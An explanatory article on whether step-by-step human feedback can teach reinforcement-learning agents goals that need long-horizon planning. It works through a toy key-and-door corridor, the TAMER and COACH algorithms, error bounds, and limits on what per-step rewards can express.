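# Whether step-by-step human feedback can convey goals that require long-horizon planning

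## What is step-level feedback, and what makes a goal long-horizon?

In step-level feedback, a person (the trainer) teaches an artificial agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, by watching it act and judging each action, or each few seconds of behaviour, as it happens. The judgement is usually a number or a simple "good" or "bad", and the agent learns to act in ways that get better judgements. The trainer does not have to write code or even be able to do the task, but does have to recognise good behaviour. That is a reasonable requirement for many goals, but less reasonable when an action's value depends on something that happens much later, that the trainer cannot see, or that the trainer would never have thought of.

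The idea is about as old as artificial intelligence. The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) proposed a "child machine" that would tend to repeat whatever led up to a reward and tend not to repeat whatever came shortly before a punishment signal. He taught one such machine a few things, but his method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success. He also noted that if the teacher has no other channel, the information that reaches the pupil cannot much exceed the number of rewards and punishments. He gave the example of a child who would end up very sore from having to learn a poem by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess.

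Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, gave the idea a precise modern form. In ordinary reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, a programmer defines the goal by writing the rule that assigns reward. Knox and Stone withheld this reward from the agent and had a person give feedback with two keys instead, so the key presses were the agent's only information about the goal. The instructions on their *Supplemental site for Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* tell people training an agent to play the video game Tetris to press "p" for approval and "n" for disapproval, with more presses for stronger feedback. Trainers may give no feedback whenever they like, and they must wait until a piece has landed before judging it.

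Step-level feedback is narrow compared with the kinds of feedback people could give. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) separates evaluation from instruction (demonstrating, or naming the right action) and from description (stating a rule or a subgoal). In its framework, a judgement can cover anything from one action in one situation, such as a household robot putting down a single object, to a whole stretch of behaviour, such as cleaning a room. Step-level feedback is evaluation at the small end of that range. It also differs from methods that add to a coded reward rather than replace it, a distinction Bahrpeyma (2026) draws in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*.

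### The key errand

A toy task helps define the terms. An agent starts in cell 2 of a corridor of five cells, numbered 0 to 4. Cell 0 holds a key, which the agent picks up by entering the cell, and cell 4 holds a locked door. Each step left or right gives a reward of −1, and reaching the door with the key gives +10 and ends the task.

The definitions here are the standard ones, as in *Part 1* of OpenAI's introductory course on reinforcement learning. A state *s* is a complete description of the situation. Here that means the agent's cell and whether it has the key, so the errand begins in *s* = (2, no key). An observation is a description that may omit some of this information. An action *a* is a move available to the agent, *a* ∈ {left, right}. A policy π is the rule the agent uses to pick an action in each state, *a* = π(*s*).

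The return is the sum of rewards from now until the end of the task, with later rewards possibly counted for less:

*G* = *r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …

The discount factor γ is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much a reward counts when it comes one step later. At γ = 1, the errand's best route (two steps left for the key, four steps right to the door) takes 6 in step penalties and earns 10, for a return of 4. At γ = 0, only the immediate reward *r*₀ counts, and the agent is called myopic. An agent with γ near 1 is far-sighted. A myopic agent guided by the errand's own rewards would have no reason to prefer left to right at the start, because a step either way gives a reward of −1.

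A high discount factor γ gives a long horizon only if each step lasts long enough. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, mention a project with γ = 0.99 and steps of 5 milliseconds, where a reward one second ahead counted for only about 0.134 of its full value.

The action value *Q* is the return to expect after taking a given action in a given state and following the policy from then on:

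*Q*^π(*s*, *a*) = E[*G* | start in *s*, take *a*, then follow π]

The star in *Q*\* means that the agent acts optimally afterwards. The optimal value of a state, *V*\*(*s*), is the *Q*\* of the best action in that state. In the errand, an agent at cell *x* without the key needs *x* steps to fetch it and 4 more to reach the door, so the optimal value is 10 − (*x* + 4) = 6 − *x*. With the key, the agent needs only 4 − *x* steps, so the optimal value is 10 − (4 − *x*) = 6 + *x*.

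| Cell | Optimal value without the key | Optimal value with the key |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (the agent has the key on arrival) | 6 |
| 1 | 5 | 7 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 |
| 4 | 2 | (task over) |

Every step towards the door makes the agent's position better if it has the key and worse if it doesn't.

Last, the advantage measures how much better an action is than what the policy would normally do in that state:

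*A*^π(*s*, *a*) = *Q*^π(*s*, *a*) − *V*^π(*s*)

where *V*^π(*s*) is the return to expect from *s* under the policy. *A*\* makes the comparison with the best action instead. At the start of the errand, *Q*\* is 4 for left and 2 for right, so *A*\* is 0 for left and −2 for right. The −2 is one wasted step plus one more to undo it.

### How TAMER learns from key presses

Knox and Stone's method, TAMER ("Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement"), rests on two assumptions about people. *Training a Robot via Human Feedback*, by Knox, Stone and Breazeal, states them. The trainer considers an action's long-term effects before judging it, and the feedback is delayed only by the time the trainer takes to decide and press a key. *Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents*, by Knox, Fasel and Stone (2009), gives the example of a checkers move that loses no pieces but that a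 trainer may still punish, knowing it will turn out badly. If people do behave this way, their feedback already accounts for an action's long-term effects, and the agent can rely on the trainer to look ahead.

The algorithm has three steps. The first is to work out which action a press was about. In Tetris there is usually no doubt, since the trainers had more than a second per piece. The other test task, Mountain Car, is harder. A simulated car has to rock back and forth between two hills until it has the momentum to climb one of them, and it acts about every 150 milliseconds, faster than anybody can respond. So TAMER spreads the credit. Given a probability density *f* over human reaction delays, each recent action gets the probability that it was the target:

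*c* = ∫ *f*(*x*) d*x*, taken over the interval that the action occupied

For Mountain Car, Knox and Stone treated all delays from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds as equally likely. If a press comes just as a 0.15-second action ends, that action gets no credit, because the assumed delay is at least 0.2 seconds. The action before it gets 0.25 of the credit, and the two before that get 0.375 each.

The second step fits a model *Ĥ*(*s*, *a*) that predicts what the trainer would give for any action in any state. This is ordinary curve-fitting. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, write it as least squares, where *H* is the feedback the trainer actually gave:

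minimise Σ [*Ĥ*(*s*, *a*) − *H*(*s*, *a*)]²

In the 2009 version, the program makes a small correction to the model after each press, in proportion to the model's error. It makes no correction when the trainer is silent, since silence may only mean that the trainer has stopped paying attention or quit. The model lets the program generalize from a few dozen presses to states the trainer never judged.

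The third step is to act:

*a* = argmax *Ĥ*(*s*, *a*)

The agent takes whichever action has the highest predicted feedback. The next state does not appear in the formula at all, so TAMER is a myopic method, with γ = 0. Nor does the agent need to experiment at random, at least with a competent trainer, who can punish a bad action until its predicted feedback drops below that of some alternative. The size of the predictions hardly matters either. If *Ĥ* puts the actions in each state in the same order as the trainer's own judgements, the resulting policy is the same. (Zhang and colleagues class TAMER among methods that read feedback as an action value, while a rival called COACH reads it as an advantage.)

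Nine people trained Tetris agents with TAMER, and by the third game the agents cleared an average of 65.89 lines per game. At that stage, the best of the earlier learning programs in Knox and Stone's comparison cleared about 5. Most trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game, saying they did not think they could get the agent to play any better. Other programs, left to learn for thousands of games, eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines. Part of that gap is presumably due to TAMER's simple linear model rather than the trainers, but Knox and Stone did expect a trained agent's performance to be limited by what its teacher tells it. In Mountain Car, the four trainers without a computer science background did as well as the other fifteen or marginally better.

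A later trial shows how flexible the method is and what kind of goal it suits. Knox and colleagues used it to teach a physical robot, Nexi, five behaviours, including walking up to an object, turning away from it, and throwing a "tantrum" when it was out of reach. The first author was the only trainer and gave feedback through two buttons. Only the feedback changed between behaviours. But the robot's only inputs were the distance and angle to the object, and these were enough to determine the right action for all five behaviours. None of them required the robot to do something that seemed bad now for a later benefit.

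The errand does require that. Imagine a trainer who wants the door open and rewards visible progress towards it, with +1 for each step right and −1 for each step left. This is a natural way to train, and each judgement is easy to defend. TAMER fits this feedback easily. In cell 2 the model predicts +1 for right and −1 for left, so the agent goes right and two steps later reaches a locked door. If the trainer then stops giving feedback, the model stops changing and the agent keeps pushing. If the trainer punishes the pushing, the agent steps back to cell 3, where the model still predicts more reward for right, and then goes back to the door. After twenty steps its return is −20.

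Knox and Stone (2014) distinguish the learning objective, which is what the agent maximises, from the task objective, which is what the trainer wants. This agent does perfectly well on the learning objective, but the trainer's presses put right above left in a state where the true value of going right is 2 and that of going left is 4. Only the order counts, so pressing harder would not help.

A real trainer would notice and start rewarding steps to the left until the agent had the key. A myopic agent can learn this too, provided that its state includes the key, and will then take the best route, but the plan has to come from the trainer. Knox, Stone and Breazeal (2013), in *Teaching Agents with Human Feedback*, concede that the trainer of a myopic agent "must micromanage" its behaviour. According to the 2014 article, this is because feedback at γ = 0 can encode a policy but not a goal, whereas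 at γ = 1 the agent can find its own way from a reward as simple as 0 for reaching the goal and −1 for every other step. If the key were moved to cell 3, the agent that learned "left until you have the key" would walk to the wrong end of the corridor, while one that had learned the goal could plan again. Far-sighted learning from human feedback has its own problems, including people's tendency to give more reward than punishment.

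*Pref-GUIDE* (2025) still starts from the same sort of real-time numerical feedback, but turns it into comparisons between nearby moments because trainers' standards shift as they watch.

### Three ways a goal can outrun the visible step

The number of steps is a poor guide to whether a goal is long-horizon in the sense that matters here. A Tetris game that clears 66 lines takes well over a hundred placements, yet a trainer can look at each one and see whether it left a hole. The errand takes only six steps, but a trainer who judges by appearances can't teach it. A goal is hard to teach step by step when the right order of the actions depends on something the trainer can't see when pressing the key, and at least three things might be missing from view.

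One is the consequence itself. The trainer of the errand can see everything in the corridor and knows what keys are for, but the benefit of the first step to the left comes only when the door opens, five steps later, so the trainer has to forecast to judge that step correctly. Forecasting is trivial in a corridor, but it may be the hardest part of the trainer's job in a task that runs for months. Knox and Stone left tasks with delayed results to future work.

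Another is hidden state, a fact that matters to the task but that the trainer, the agent or both cannot see. Suppose the trainer watches through a camera that shows where the agent is but not what it is carrying. In cell 2, left is worth 4 and right 2 if the agent doesn't have the key, but left is worth 6 and right 8 if it does. The correct feedback is therefore opposite in the two cases, although the camera image is the same. A trainer who had watched from the start could work out whether the agent had the key, but one who started watching halfway through could not, however far ahead they planned. A similar problem occurred with the robot Nexi, which relied on infrared cameras to locate the object. When the object left their range, Nexi kept acting on its last known position. Knox and colleagues found that sessions failed most often because the trainer didn't realise this, so they fitted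 an alarm.

The third is the strategy. Here the trainer sees the whole corridor and has unlimited patience, but does not know that the object in cell 0 opens the door. The trainer therefore mistakes steps to the left for wandering and punishes them. Knox and Stone noted in 2009 that always taking the action with the highest predicted feedback is enough only if the trainer knows which actions are available and what they are worth. Otherwise, the agent needs some other way to try actions. Random exploration would eventually bring the agent to cell 0, but the feedback for going there would not change unless the trainer happened to see the door open and drew the right conclusion.

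## Could a perfect trainer convey a long-horizon goal one step at a time?

Yes, if the trainer already knows how to reach the goal. Suppose the trainer of the key errand has worked out the optimal action value *Q*\* of every move and gives that number as feedback. At the start, left gets 4 and right gets 2. In cell 1, left gets 5 and right gets 3. Once the agent has the key, its four steps to the right get 6, 7, 8 and 9. A TAMER agent, which takes the action with the highest predicted feedback, goes left twice, then right four times, and opens the door. This agent is just as myopic as the one that got stuck at the locked door, but it receives different feedback.

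The same argument works for any task. An optimal policy is one that takes an action with the highest *Q*\* in every state, so if the feedback *H*(*s*, *a*) equals *Q*\*(*s*, *a*), then

argmax *H*(*s*, *a*) = argmax *Q*\*(*s*, *a*) = π\*(*s*)

A task of six million steps is no harder here than a task of six. The optimal advantage *A*\* would work equally well as feedback, because subtracting the state's value from the *Q*\* of every action doesn't change how the actions rank. A trainer using *A*\* would give 0 for each step on the best route and −2 for each step in the wrong direction.

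TAMER relies on trainers to give roughly this kind of feedback, and *Correct Me if I am Wrong* (Chisari, Welschehold and colleagues, 2022) describes TAMER as a way of learning *Q*\* directly from the teacher.

The trainer still has to solve the whole errand, though. To arrive at the 4 for the first step left, the trainer has to know that the object in cell 0 is a key, that the door needs it, and that no route is shorter than six steps. According to *Truncated Horizon Policy Search* (Sun, Bagnell and Boots, 2018), a learner with access to the exact optimal value of every state needs a planning horizon of only one step. This greatly reduces the learner's planning, but somebody had to look all the way ahead to get those values. So the argument establishes that one number per step is enough to convey a long-horizon plan, but it is no evidence that a person could come up with the numbers.

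### What a small error costs

A trainer who is nearly perfect will sometimes be slightly wrong, and one might worry that slight errors early in a long task snowball. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved a result that makes the cost easy to count, now known as the performance difference lemma. It relates the returns of any two policies. With the optimal policy as one of them and γ = 1, it becomes

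*V*\*(*s*₀) − *V*^π(*s*₀) = E[ −*A*\*(*s*₀, *a*₀) − *A*\*(*s*₁, *a*₁) − … ]

where the states and actions are the ones that occur when the agent follows its own policy π. The agent's shortfall is the sum of what it gives up at each step. (Kakade and Langford's version has a discount factor. Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, give the version for a fixed number of steps, which is the one needed here.)

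The proof is short. On average, the advantage of an action is the reward it brings plus the change in optimal value:

*A*\*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) = *r*ₜ + *V*\*(*s*ₜ₊₁) − *V*\*(*s*ₜ)

In the sum over all steps, every intermediate *V*\* appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel. The sum equals the agent's actual return minus *V*\*(*s*₀).

The agent that walked straight to the locked door provides a check. It gave up 2 points on each of its two steps to the right and 1 on each of the 18 pushes that followed, for a total of 22. Counting the return directly gives the same total. After twenty steps, the agent's return was −20. The best route from cell 4 without the key is still worth 2, so the agent could at best have ended on −18, which is 22 less than the 4 available at the start.

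Now suppose that every piece of feedback is within ε of *Q*\*. Let *a*\* be the best action in some state and *b* the action that the agent takes instead. The agent took *b*, so *b* must have had at least as much feedback as *a*\*. But the trainer can have overrated *b* by at most ε and underrated *a*\* by at most ε:

*Q*\*(*s*, *b*) ≥ *H*(*s*, *b*) − ε ≥ *H*(*s*, *a*\*) − ε ≥ *Q*\*(*s*, *a*\*) − 2ε

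So the agent loses at most 2ε per step, and by the lemma the total loss over *T* steps is at most 2ε*T*. With ε = 0.1, this bound is 2 points over 10 steps and 200 points over 1,000. To guarantee a loss of no more than 1 point, the trainer has to be accurate to within 0.05 over 10 steps and 0.0005 over 1,000.

Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, derived the equivalent bound for tasks that go on forever with a discount factor γ below 1. Their bound is 2ε/(1 − γ), so γ = 0.999 corresponds to *T* = 1,000. They also warn that a small loss in return can still be a complete failure. Suppose that only opening the door earned points in the errand, and that γ = 0.5. The 10 points come on the sixth step, so an agent that never opened the door would lose 10 × 0.5⁵, or about 0.31 points, measured from the start.

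Errors can add up this way. Suppose an agent can do each step of a 1,000-step job carefully or sloppily, and each sloppy step loses 0.2 points but doesn't affect later steps. If the trainer underrates careful work by 0.1 and overrates sloppy work by 0.1, the two get equal feedback, so the agent has no reason to prefer careful work and could lose 200 points by being sloppy throughout. Sun and colleagues constructed a less artificial-looking example for the discounted setting, in which the estimated state values are close to the true ones but rank the actions differently. An agent that acts greedily on these values, which have error ε, loses an amount of the order of γε/(1 − γ).

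However, the agent's choice depends only on how the actions rank, so small errors often do no harm. If the best action is better than the next best by more than 2ε, no error of size ε can swap them. In the middle cells of the errand, the gap between left and right is always 2, so a trainer whose ratings were all wrong by 0.9 would still send the agent the correct way from each of those cells, and the loss would be 0 in a corridor of any length. A long task's sensitivity to error therefore depends on the number of steps at which the alternatives are closer together than twice the trainer's error, rather than on the total number of steps.

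But a longer corridor makes *Q*\* harder to give. Suppose the corridor has 1,001 cells, the door pays 2,000, and the agent starts in cell 500. Moving left is then worth 500 and moving right 498. A trainer whose ratings are accurate to 1% could be out by 5 in either direction, which is enough to reverse their order. The advantages are still 0 and −2, and a trainer can give those without knowing how long the corridor is, by recognizing that a step back takes another step to undo.

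Assuming an error of at most ε *everywhere* is also generous. It suits a trainer who understands the task but is a little imprecise, rather than one who has misunderstood it. One wrong belief about the distant future can make ε so large that the bound guarantees nothing. For example, a trainer who believes that the door is unlocked would rate the first step right at 8, when it is worth 2, and the first step left at 6, when it is worth 4. Here ε is 6, and the bound allows the agent to lose 12 points per step.

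### Where the trainer has to be right

The sum in the lemma runs over the states the agent visits, which may not be on the ideal route. If the agent leaves that route, the quality of the feedback matters in the states it reaches instead. Step-level feedback is well suited to this because the trainer watches and judges the agent's own behaviour.

Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, turned this into an algorithm called AggreVaTe. The learner runs its current policy up to a random moment and tries an action. An expert then finishes the task, and the learner records the total loss over the rest of the task. This amounts to measuring the expert's action value in a state the learner reached. After many rounds, the learner's extra loss compared with the expert grows only in proportion to *T* and to the average error per step. Learners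 trained only on the expert's own runs have no comparable guarantee, since one mistake can take them to a state the expert never visited.

According to more recent theory by Viano and colleagues, the apparent benefit of asking the expert along the way disappears if the learner can represent the expert's policy exactly, but asking becomes essential if the learner can represent only the expert's action values. They gave an algorithm for the second case that does as well as the expert by asking what to do in states it has reached itself. They also proved that, without stronger assumptions, learning only from recordings of the expert must get harder, whatever the method, as the number of states or the complexity of the expert's policy grows. In their experiments, asking helped most when the learner's neural network was much smaller than the expert's.

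An agent can also depend less on the trainer by doing some of the planning itself. Sun and colleagues analysed a learner that adds up the task's real costs for the next *k* steps and uses estimated values only after that. At γ = 0.99, and leaving out constant factors, the possible loss falls from about 99ε when the agent looks one step ahead to 9.5ε at ten steps and 0.6ε at a hundred. However, this learner needs the real costs, which a TAMER agent doesn't have.

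### The same numbers in a far-sighted agent

So far the agent has treated feedback as a score for comparing actions. If a far-sighted agent adds it up as reward instead, *Q*\* is a disastrous choice of feedback.

Suppose the agent is partway through the errand, in cell 3 with the key. Finishing earns a feedback of 9, once. Stepping back to cell 2 earns 7 and returning to cell 3 earns 8, so the agent gains 15 points, ends up where it started, and can do it again. After five rounds it has 75 points and the door is still shut. A moderate discount doesn't help. If the trainer's numbers stay the same, any γ above about 0.2 makes it worth stepping back from the door at least once. This happens because each *Q*\* already includes all the later rewards, so an agent that adds up *Q*\* values counts the 10 points for the door at every step without having to open it.

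With *A*\* there is no such profit. Every step on the best route gets 0. A round of shuttling gets −2 for the step back and 0 for the step forward, so it only loses points. (*A*\* is also what the errand's own rewards turn into under potential-based shaping, with *V*\* as the score attached to each state.)

| Feedback | Finishing from cell 3 | One round of shuttling | What a far-sighted agent (γ = 1) does |
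|---|---|---|---|
| *Q*\* | 9 | 7 + 8 = 15 | shuttles forever |
| *A*\* | 0 | −2 + 0 = −2 | opens the door |
| *A*\* plus 1.1 | 1.1 | −0.9 + 1.1 = 0.2 | shuttles forever |
| 0 if right, −1 if wrong | 0 | −1 + 0 = −1 | opens the door |
| +1 if right, 0 if wrong | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | shuttles forever |

A myopic agent opens the door in all five cases, because the actions rank in the same order in every row. What a far-sighted agent does depends on whether the trainer uses 0 or 1 to mean "fine".

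Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, worked out when advantage can safely be used as reward. They studied a different kind of feedback, in which a person sees two short stretches of behaviour and picks the better one. Most algorithms for this assume that people pick the stretch with more reward. Knox and colleagues think it more likely that people pick the one with better decisions, meaning less regret, where regret is the sum of −*A*\* over the steps. Their illustration has the same numbers as the errand. From the start, two steps left and two steps right both earn −2 in reward, but the steps left have a regret of 0 and the steps right have a regret of 4. Anybody who knows about the key would prefer the steps left. If people do choose this way, an algorithm meant to learn their reward function instead estimates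 *A*\* and mistakenly uses it as reward.

The mistake is harmless with the exact *A*\*, whose highest value in every state is 0 by definition. Knox and colleagues proved that when the highest reward available in every state is 0, the optimal policies are exactly those that always take a highest-reward action. No policy can collect more than 0 in total, and a policy that always takes a highest-reward action collects 0. The best possible future return is therefore 0 from every state, so only the immediate reward affects which action is best. The discount factor doesn't matter either, because it multiplies a future return of 0.

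An estimate of *A*\* need not have a maximum of 0 in each state, and comparisons alone can't fix this, because adding the same constant to every step leaves all comparisons between stretches of equal length unchanged. The third row of the table shows the effect such a constant can have. Knox and colleagues predicted that a far-sighted agent would never finish if going round the most rewarding loop earned more than 0, and that if every loop earned less than 0, it would head for an ending even when it would do better to carry on. They tested this in 1,080 training runs on 90 small grid worlds, using computer-generated preferences that followed the regret model. The far-sighted agent and the greedy one performed differently in 75 runs, and the prediction held in 73 of them. (In the other two, both agents were close to optimal.) When the researchers shifted the estimates so that the maximum in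 each state was exactly 0, the difference disappeared. Adding zero-reward steps after the end of the task to the training data instead brought the maxima closer to 0 but not all the way.

Planning ahead on *A*\* wastes effort even where it does no harm. In the same paper, agents learned faster from *A*\* than from the task's original reward, but they still had to learn through practice which actions were best, something a greedy agent could determine from *A*\* immediately. Knox and colleagues therefore recommend acting greedily on the estimate of *A*\*.

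They also use the result to explain why language models are usually trained on human preferences with γ = 0, which treats each reply as a separate task even though a conversation can go on for many turns. This seems hard to justify if the learned score is a reward, but an advantage already takes the rest of the conversation into account, so γ = 0 is fine. This interpretation makes the method more coherent only to the extent that the people comparing replies think about where the conversation is going.

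### Goals that no reward per step can express

Both *Q*\* and *A*\* start from a task that already has a Markov reward, which depends only on the current state and action and which the agent adds up over time. Some goals can't be expressed this way, and even an infallible trainer could not find the right numbers for them.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, studied this question with an imaginary designer, Alice, who has to convey a task to a learning agent, Bob, through reward alone. In the simplest version, Alice's task is a set of acceptable policies. A reward function expresses the task if all the acceptable policies get the same return and every other policy gets less. They proved that no reward function can express some of these tasks, and that the same is true of some tasks in which Alice ranks policies or sequences of states and actions.

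One of their examples has two states and two actions, and is easier to follow with some furniture. A robot goes back and forth between two rooms and plays either jazz or folk in each. Its owner wants different music in the two rooms and doesn't care which goes where. Let *J*₁ and *F*₁ be the rewards for jazz and folk in room 1, and *J*₂ and *F*₂ those in room 2. Both acceptable policies must earn the maximum, *M*:

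*J*₁ + *F*₂ = *M* and *F*₁ + *J*₂ = *M*

Adding these up and rearranging gives

(*J*₁ + *J*₂) + (*F*₁ + *F*₂) = 2*M*

Neither bracket can be more than *M*, so both must equal *M*. But the brackets are the returns for playing jazz everywhere and folk everywhere, which the owner wanted to rule out. (Discounting changes the weight of each room but not the argument.) The owner cares about how the choices in two rooms relate to each other, and a reward for one room at a time cannot express that. For a similar reason, such a reward cannot express "always move in the same direction", where any direction will do.

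Abel and colleagues also found such cases when they drew sets of acceptable policies at random for environments with a handful of states and actions. In nearly every setting they tried, some of the sets had no matching reward function. Sets whose policies differed more from one another were less likely to have one. They also found an efficient procedure that determines whether a given task has a reward function and constructs one if it does, but it requires rewards that can take any value. If rewards are limited to a fixed set of values, which is closer to the situation of a trainer with a few buttons, the design problem becomes NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows an efficient way to solve it in general.

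A trainer who labels actions can get round part of this by being less ambitious. The owner of the robot can just decide on jazz in room 1 and folk in room 2, and give 0 for those choices and −1 for anything else. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, point out that a Markov reward can always express a single policy, as long as the policy picks one definite action in each state. Because the highest label in each state is 0, the result by Knox and colleagues applies, and the labels work for myopic and far-sighted agents alike. The errand has only eight states in which the agent has to choose, four with the key and four without, so eight correct labels are enough to specify everything it should do. (If the right action depends on what happened earlier, the state has to include a record of it.)

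The labels leave out everything else the owner knew. If the jazz records for room 1 go missing, the learner can't tell from the feedback that folk in room 1 and jazz in room 2 would have been just as good. The labels also apply to only one environment. Abel and colleagues proved that a task can have a suitable reward function in each of several environments without having one that works in all of them.

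Skalse and Abate also object to settling for a single best policy because agents in complicated environments seldom find it. Feedback should therefore also rank the imperfect policies an agent might end up with, but Markov rewards are much more limited in doing this. They can't in general express an aversion to risk, such as preferring a reliable 5 points to an even chance of 11 or nothing. Nor can they usually express a requirement like "always be able to return to the start", which concerns what the agent could do rather than what it does. A trainer can still label the safe choice as right in a particular state, or punish the step that would cut off the way back, but this feedback doesn't convey the preference behind it.

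Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, shows the same split between the best policy and the rest. A walker follows one of three parallel paths along a cliff forever, and can jump down to a lower path but not climb back up. Pitis assigns a value of 100 to staying on the low path, 0 to the middle one and 50 to the high one, along with values for some routes that switch between them. These preferences don't seem irrational, yet no reward on three states with a fixed discount factor reproduces them. At γ = 0.9, rewards fitted to the other routes put the low path at −30 and the middle path at −20, which reverses their order. Pitis nevertheless proves that whenever preferences satisfy certain axioms of rationality, some ordinary reward with a fixed discount gives the optimal policy its correct value, though it may give other policies the wrong values.

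Right-or-wrong labels treat every mistake as equally bad, which matters a lot for an agent that can't follow them perfectly. Ross and Bagnell give the example of learning to drive along the edge of a cliff. A learner that only tries to minimize its disagreements with an expert may do best by driving off immediately, because the expert just goes straight after that and is very easy to match. Graded feedback avoids this by penalizing the fatal turn according to how much harm it does.

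But graded feedback can mislead a learner too, as in this example, also from Ross and Bagnell. Two roads lead to the goal, a short one with cliffs on both sides and a long, safe one. An expert driver would take the short road, so the expert's action values favour it. Those values are correct for the expert, but they are calculated as if the expert will drive the rest of the way. A less skilled learner that follows them takes the short road and eventually falls off, although it could have managed the long one.

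## What do people mean when they reward or punish a single step?

Unlike the perfect trainer in the previous section, a real person with a "good" key and a "bad" key usually has no exact definition of the feedback in mind. A key press could mean at least three things. It could be a reward, which the trainer expects the agent to collect as much of as possible over time. It could be a label that marks the action as correct or incorrect. Or it could mean that the action was better or worse than what the agent usually does.

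To see how these differ, suppose the agent in the key errand can also wait for a step, with the usual reward of −1. If the agent acts optimally after its first step, going left first is worth 4, waiting 3 and going right 2. A trainer who gives rewards gives waiting −1, like any other step. A trainer who labels actions marks waiting as incorrect, because going left is better. A trainer who comments on improvement compares waiting with what the agent usually does. If the agent has always gone right, waiting is an improvement (3 − 2 = 1), but if it has always gone left, waiting is worse (3 − 4 = −1).

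Early projects often treated feedback as reward, and this had some success in controlling a prosthetic arm and in an online chat room. Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) questioned this approach by studying how untrained people taught a simulated robot. Later methods such as TAMER treated feedback as a judgement of the action. But both approaches assume that the same action in the same situation deserves the same feedback, whatever the agent did before.

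### The same step from three different dogs

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues tested that assumption in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017). They asked people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to train a virtual dog to walk to a yellow square as fast as possible without touching the green ones. After every step, participants gave feedback on a slider from −50 to 50. Its labels included scolding, a mild electric shock, praise and treats, with "do nothing" at 0.

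Each participant trained one dog for three rounds. In the first two rounds, a "bad" dog walked straight through the green squares, an "alright" dog avoided them by a needlessly long route, and a "good" dog took the shortest permitted route. In the third round, every dog took the "alright" route regardless of feedback, so all participants judged the same first step, from dogs that differed only in their history.

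| Dog's behaviour in the first two rounds | Mean feedback | Median feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People tended to reward the step when it was an improvement and punish it otherwise. The difference in feedback between the formerly bad dog and each of the other two dogs was statistically significant, but the difference between those two was not.

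This is good evidence that feedback doesn't depend only on the action and the situation, but it doesn't fit the idea that people judge only improvement either. If they did, the "alright" dog should have received about 0, because it did what it always did, and the formerly good dog should have had the worst score. Perhaps people compared the step with the best route as well as with the dog's past, or perhaps they were annoyed that the "alright" dog had ignored two rounds of feedback. The experiment can't separate these explanations. Ratings also varied a lot between people, with standard deviations of more than 20 points in every group.

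### COACH: feedback as advantage

MacGlashan and colleagues built an algorithm on this finding, called COACH ("Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans"). It takes feedback to be an estimate of the advantage *A*^π, which measures an action against the agent's current policy. The policy is random and gives each action a probability π(*s*, *a*), which depends on some adjustable numbers θ. After each action, the program changes θ by

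Δθ = α · *f* · ∇π(*s*, *a*) / π(*s*, *a*)

where *f* is the feedback, α is the learning rate, and ∇π(*s*, *a*) is the direction in which changing θ makes the action more probable fastest. Positive feedback makes the action more likely, negative feedback makes it less likely, and zero changes nothing.

For example, suppose a single number θ controls the agent's choice at the start of the errand, so that it goes left with probability 1/(1 + e^−θ). At θ = 0, left and right are equally likely. With α = 1, a feedback of +1 for going left raises θ by 0.5 and the probability of left to about 0.62. A feedback of −1 for going right would have had the same effect.

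Dividing by π(*s*, *a*) makes up for the fact that the agent seldom tries its less likely actions. Averaged over the agent's choices in a state, the division cancels and the update is proportional to

Σ ∇π(*s*, *a*) *f*(*s*, *a*), summed over the actions

By a standard theorem, if *f* is the action value *Q*^π, following this update across the states the agent visits raises the expected return. Subtracting the same number from the feedback for every action in a state does not change the average update, because the action probabilities always add up to 1, so their changes add up to 0. The advantage is *Q*^π minus *V*^π(*s*), which is the same for every action in a state, so it works too. In both cases COACH converges to a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves.

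The advantage also matches three habits that MacGlashan and colleagues say professional animal trainers learn. Trainers reduce the reward for an action as the animal adopts it, give stronger feedback for bigger changes, and reward a mediocre action while it is still progress but punish it later. With advantage feedback, an action the agent now always takes gets 0, which leaves COACH's behavior unchanged. TAMER can instead rate the action lower when feedback drops, and in one of the robot trials this made it unlearn what the trainer had taught.

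To give the exact advantage, a trainer would have to see the agent's policy, but people can only guess it from behaviour. They are also slower than the agent, as in Mountain Car; the robot in the trials acted every 33 milliseconds. The real-time version of COACH therefore applies each piece of feedback to what the agent was doing a fixed time earlier. It also keeps an eligibility trace, a fading record of earlier actions, so one press can change the probabilities of several actions. If the record never fades, each action gets credit for all the feedback that follows it, as happens when an agent adds up feedback as reward.

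In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) examined how COACH behaves when the trainer's feedback is the task's immediate reward, a label (1 for correct, 0 for incorrect), or the advantage. Their abstract lists all three as cases in which COACH can behave suboptimally, but they argue this only for the reward and the label, and only when the discount factor γ is below 1. For advantage feedback, they accept the original convergence argument.

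COACH ignores the discount factor γ. In one paper's example, going left gives rewards of 4 and then 10, while going right gives 10 immediately. Left is better only if 4 + 10γ is more than 10, which requires γ above 0.6, but COACH would choose left even at γ = 0.5. The agent therefore gives later rewards too much weight, which matters less for long-horizon goals, where γ is close to 1.

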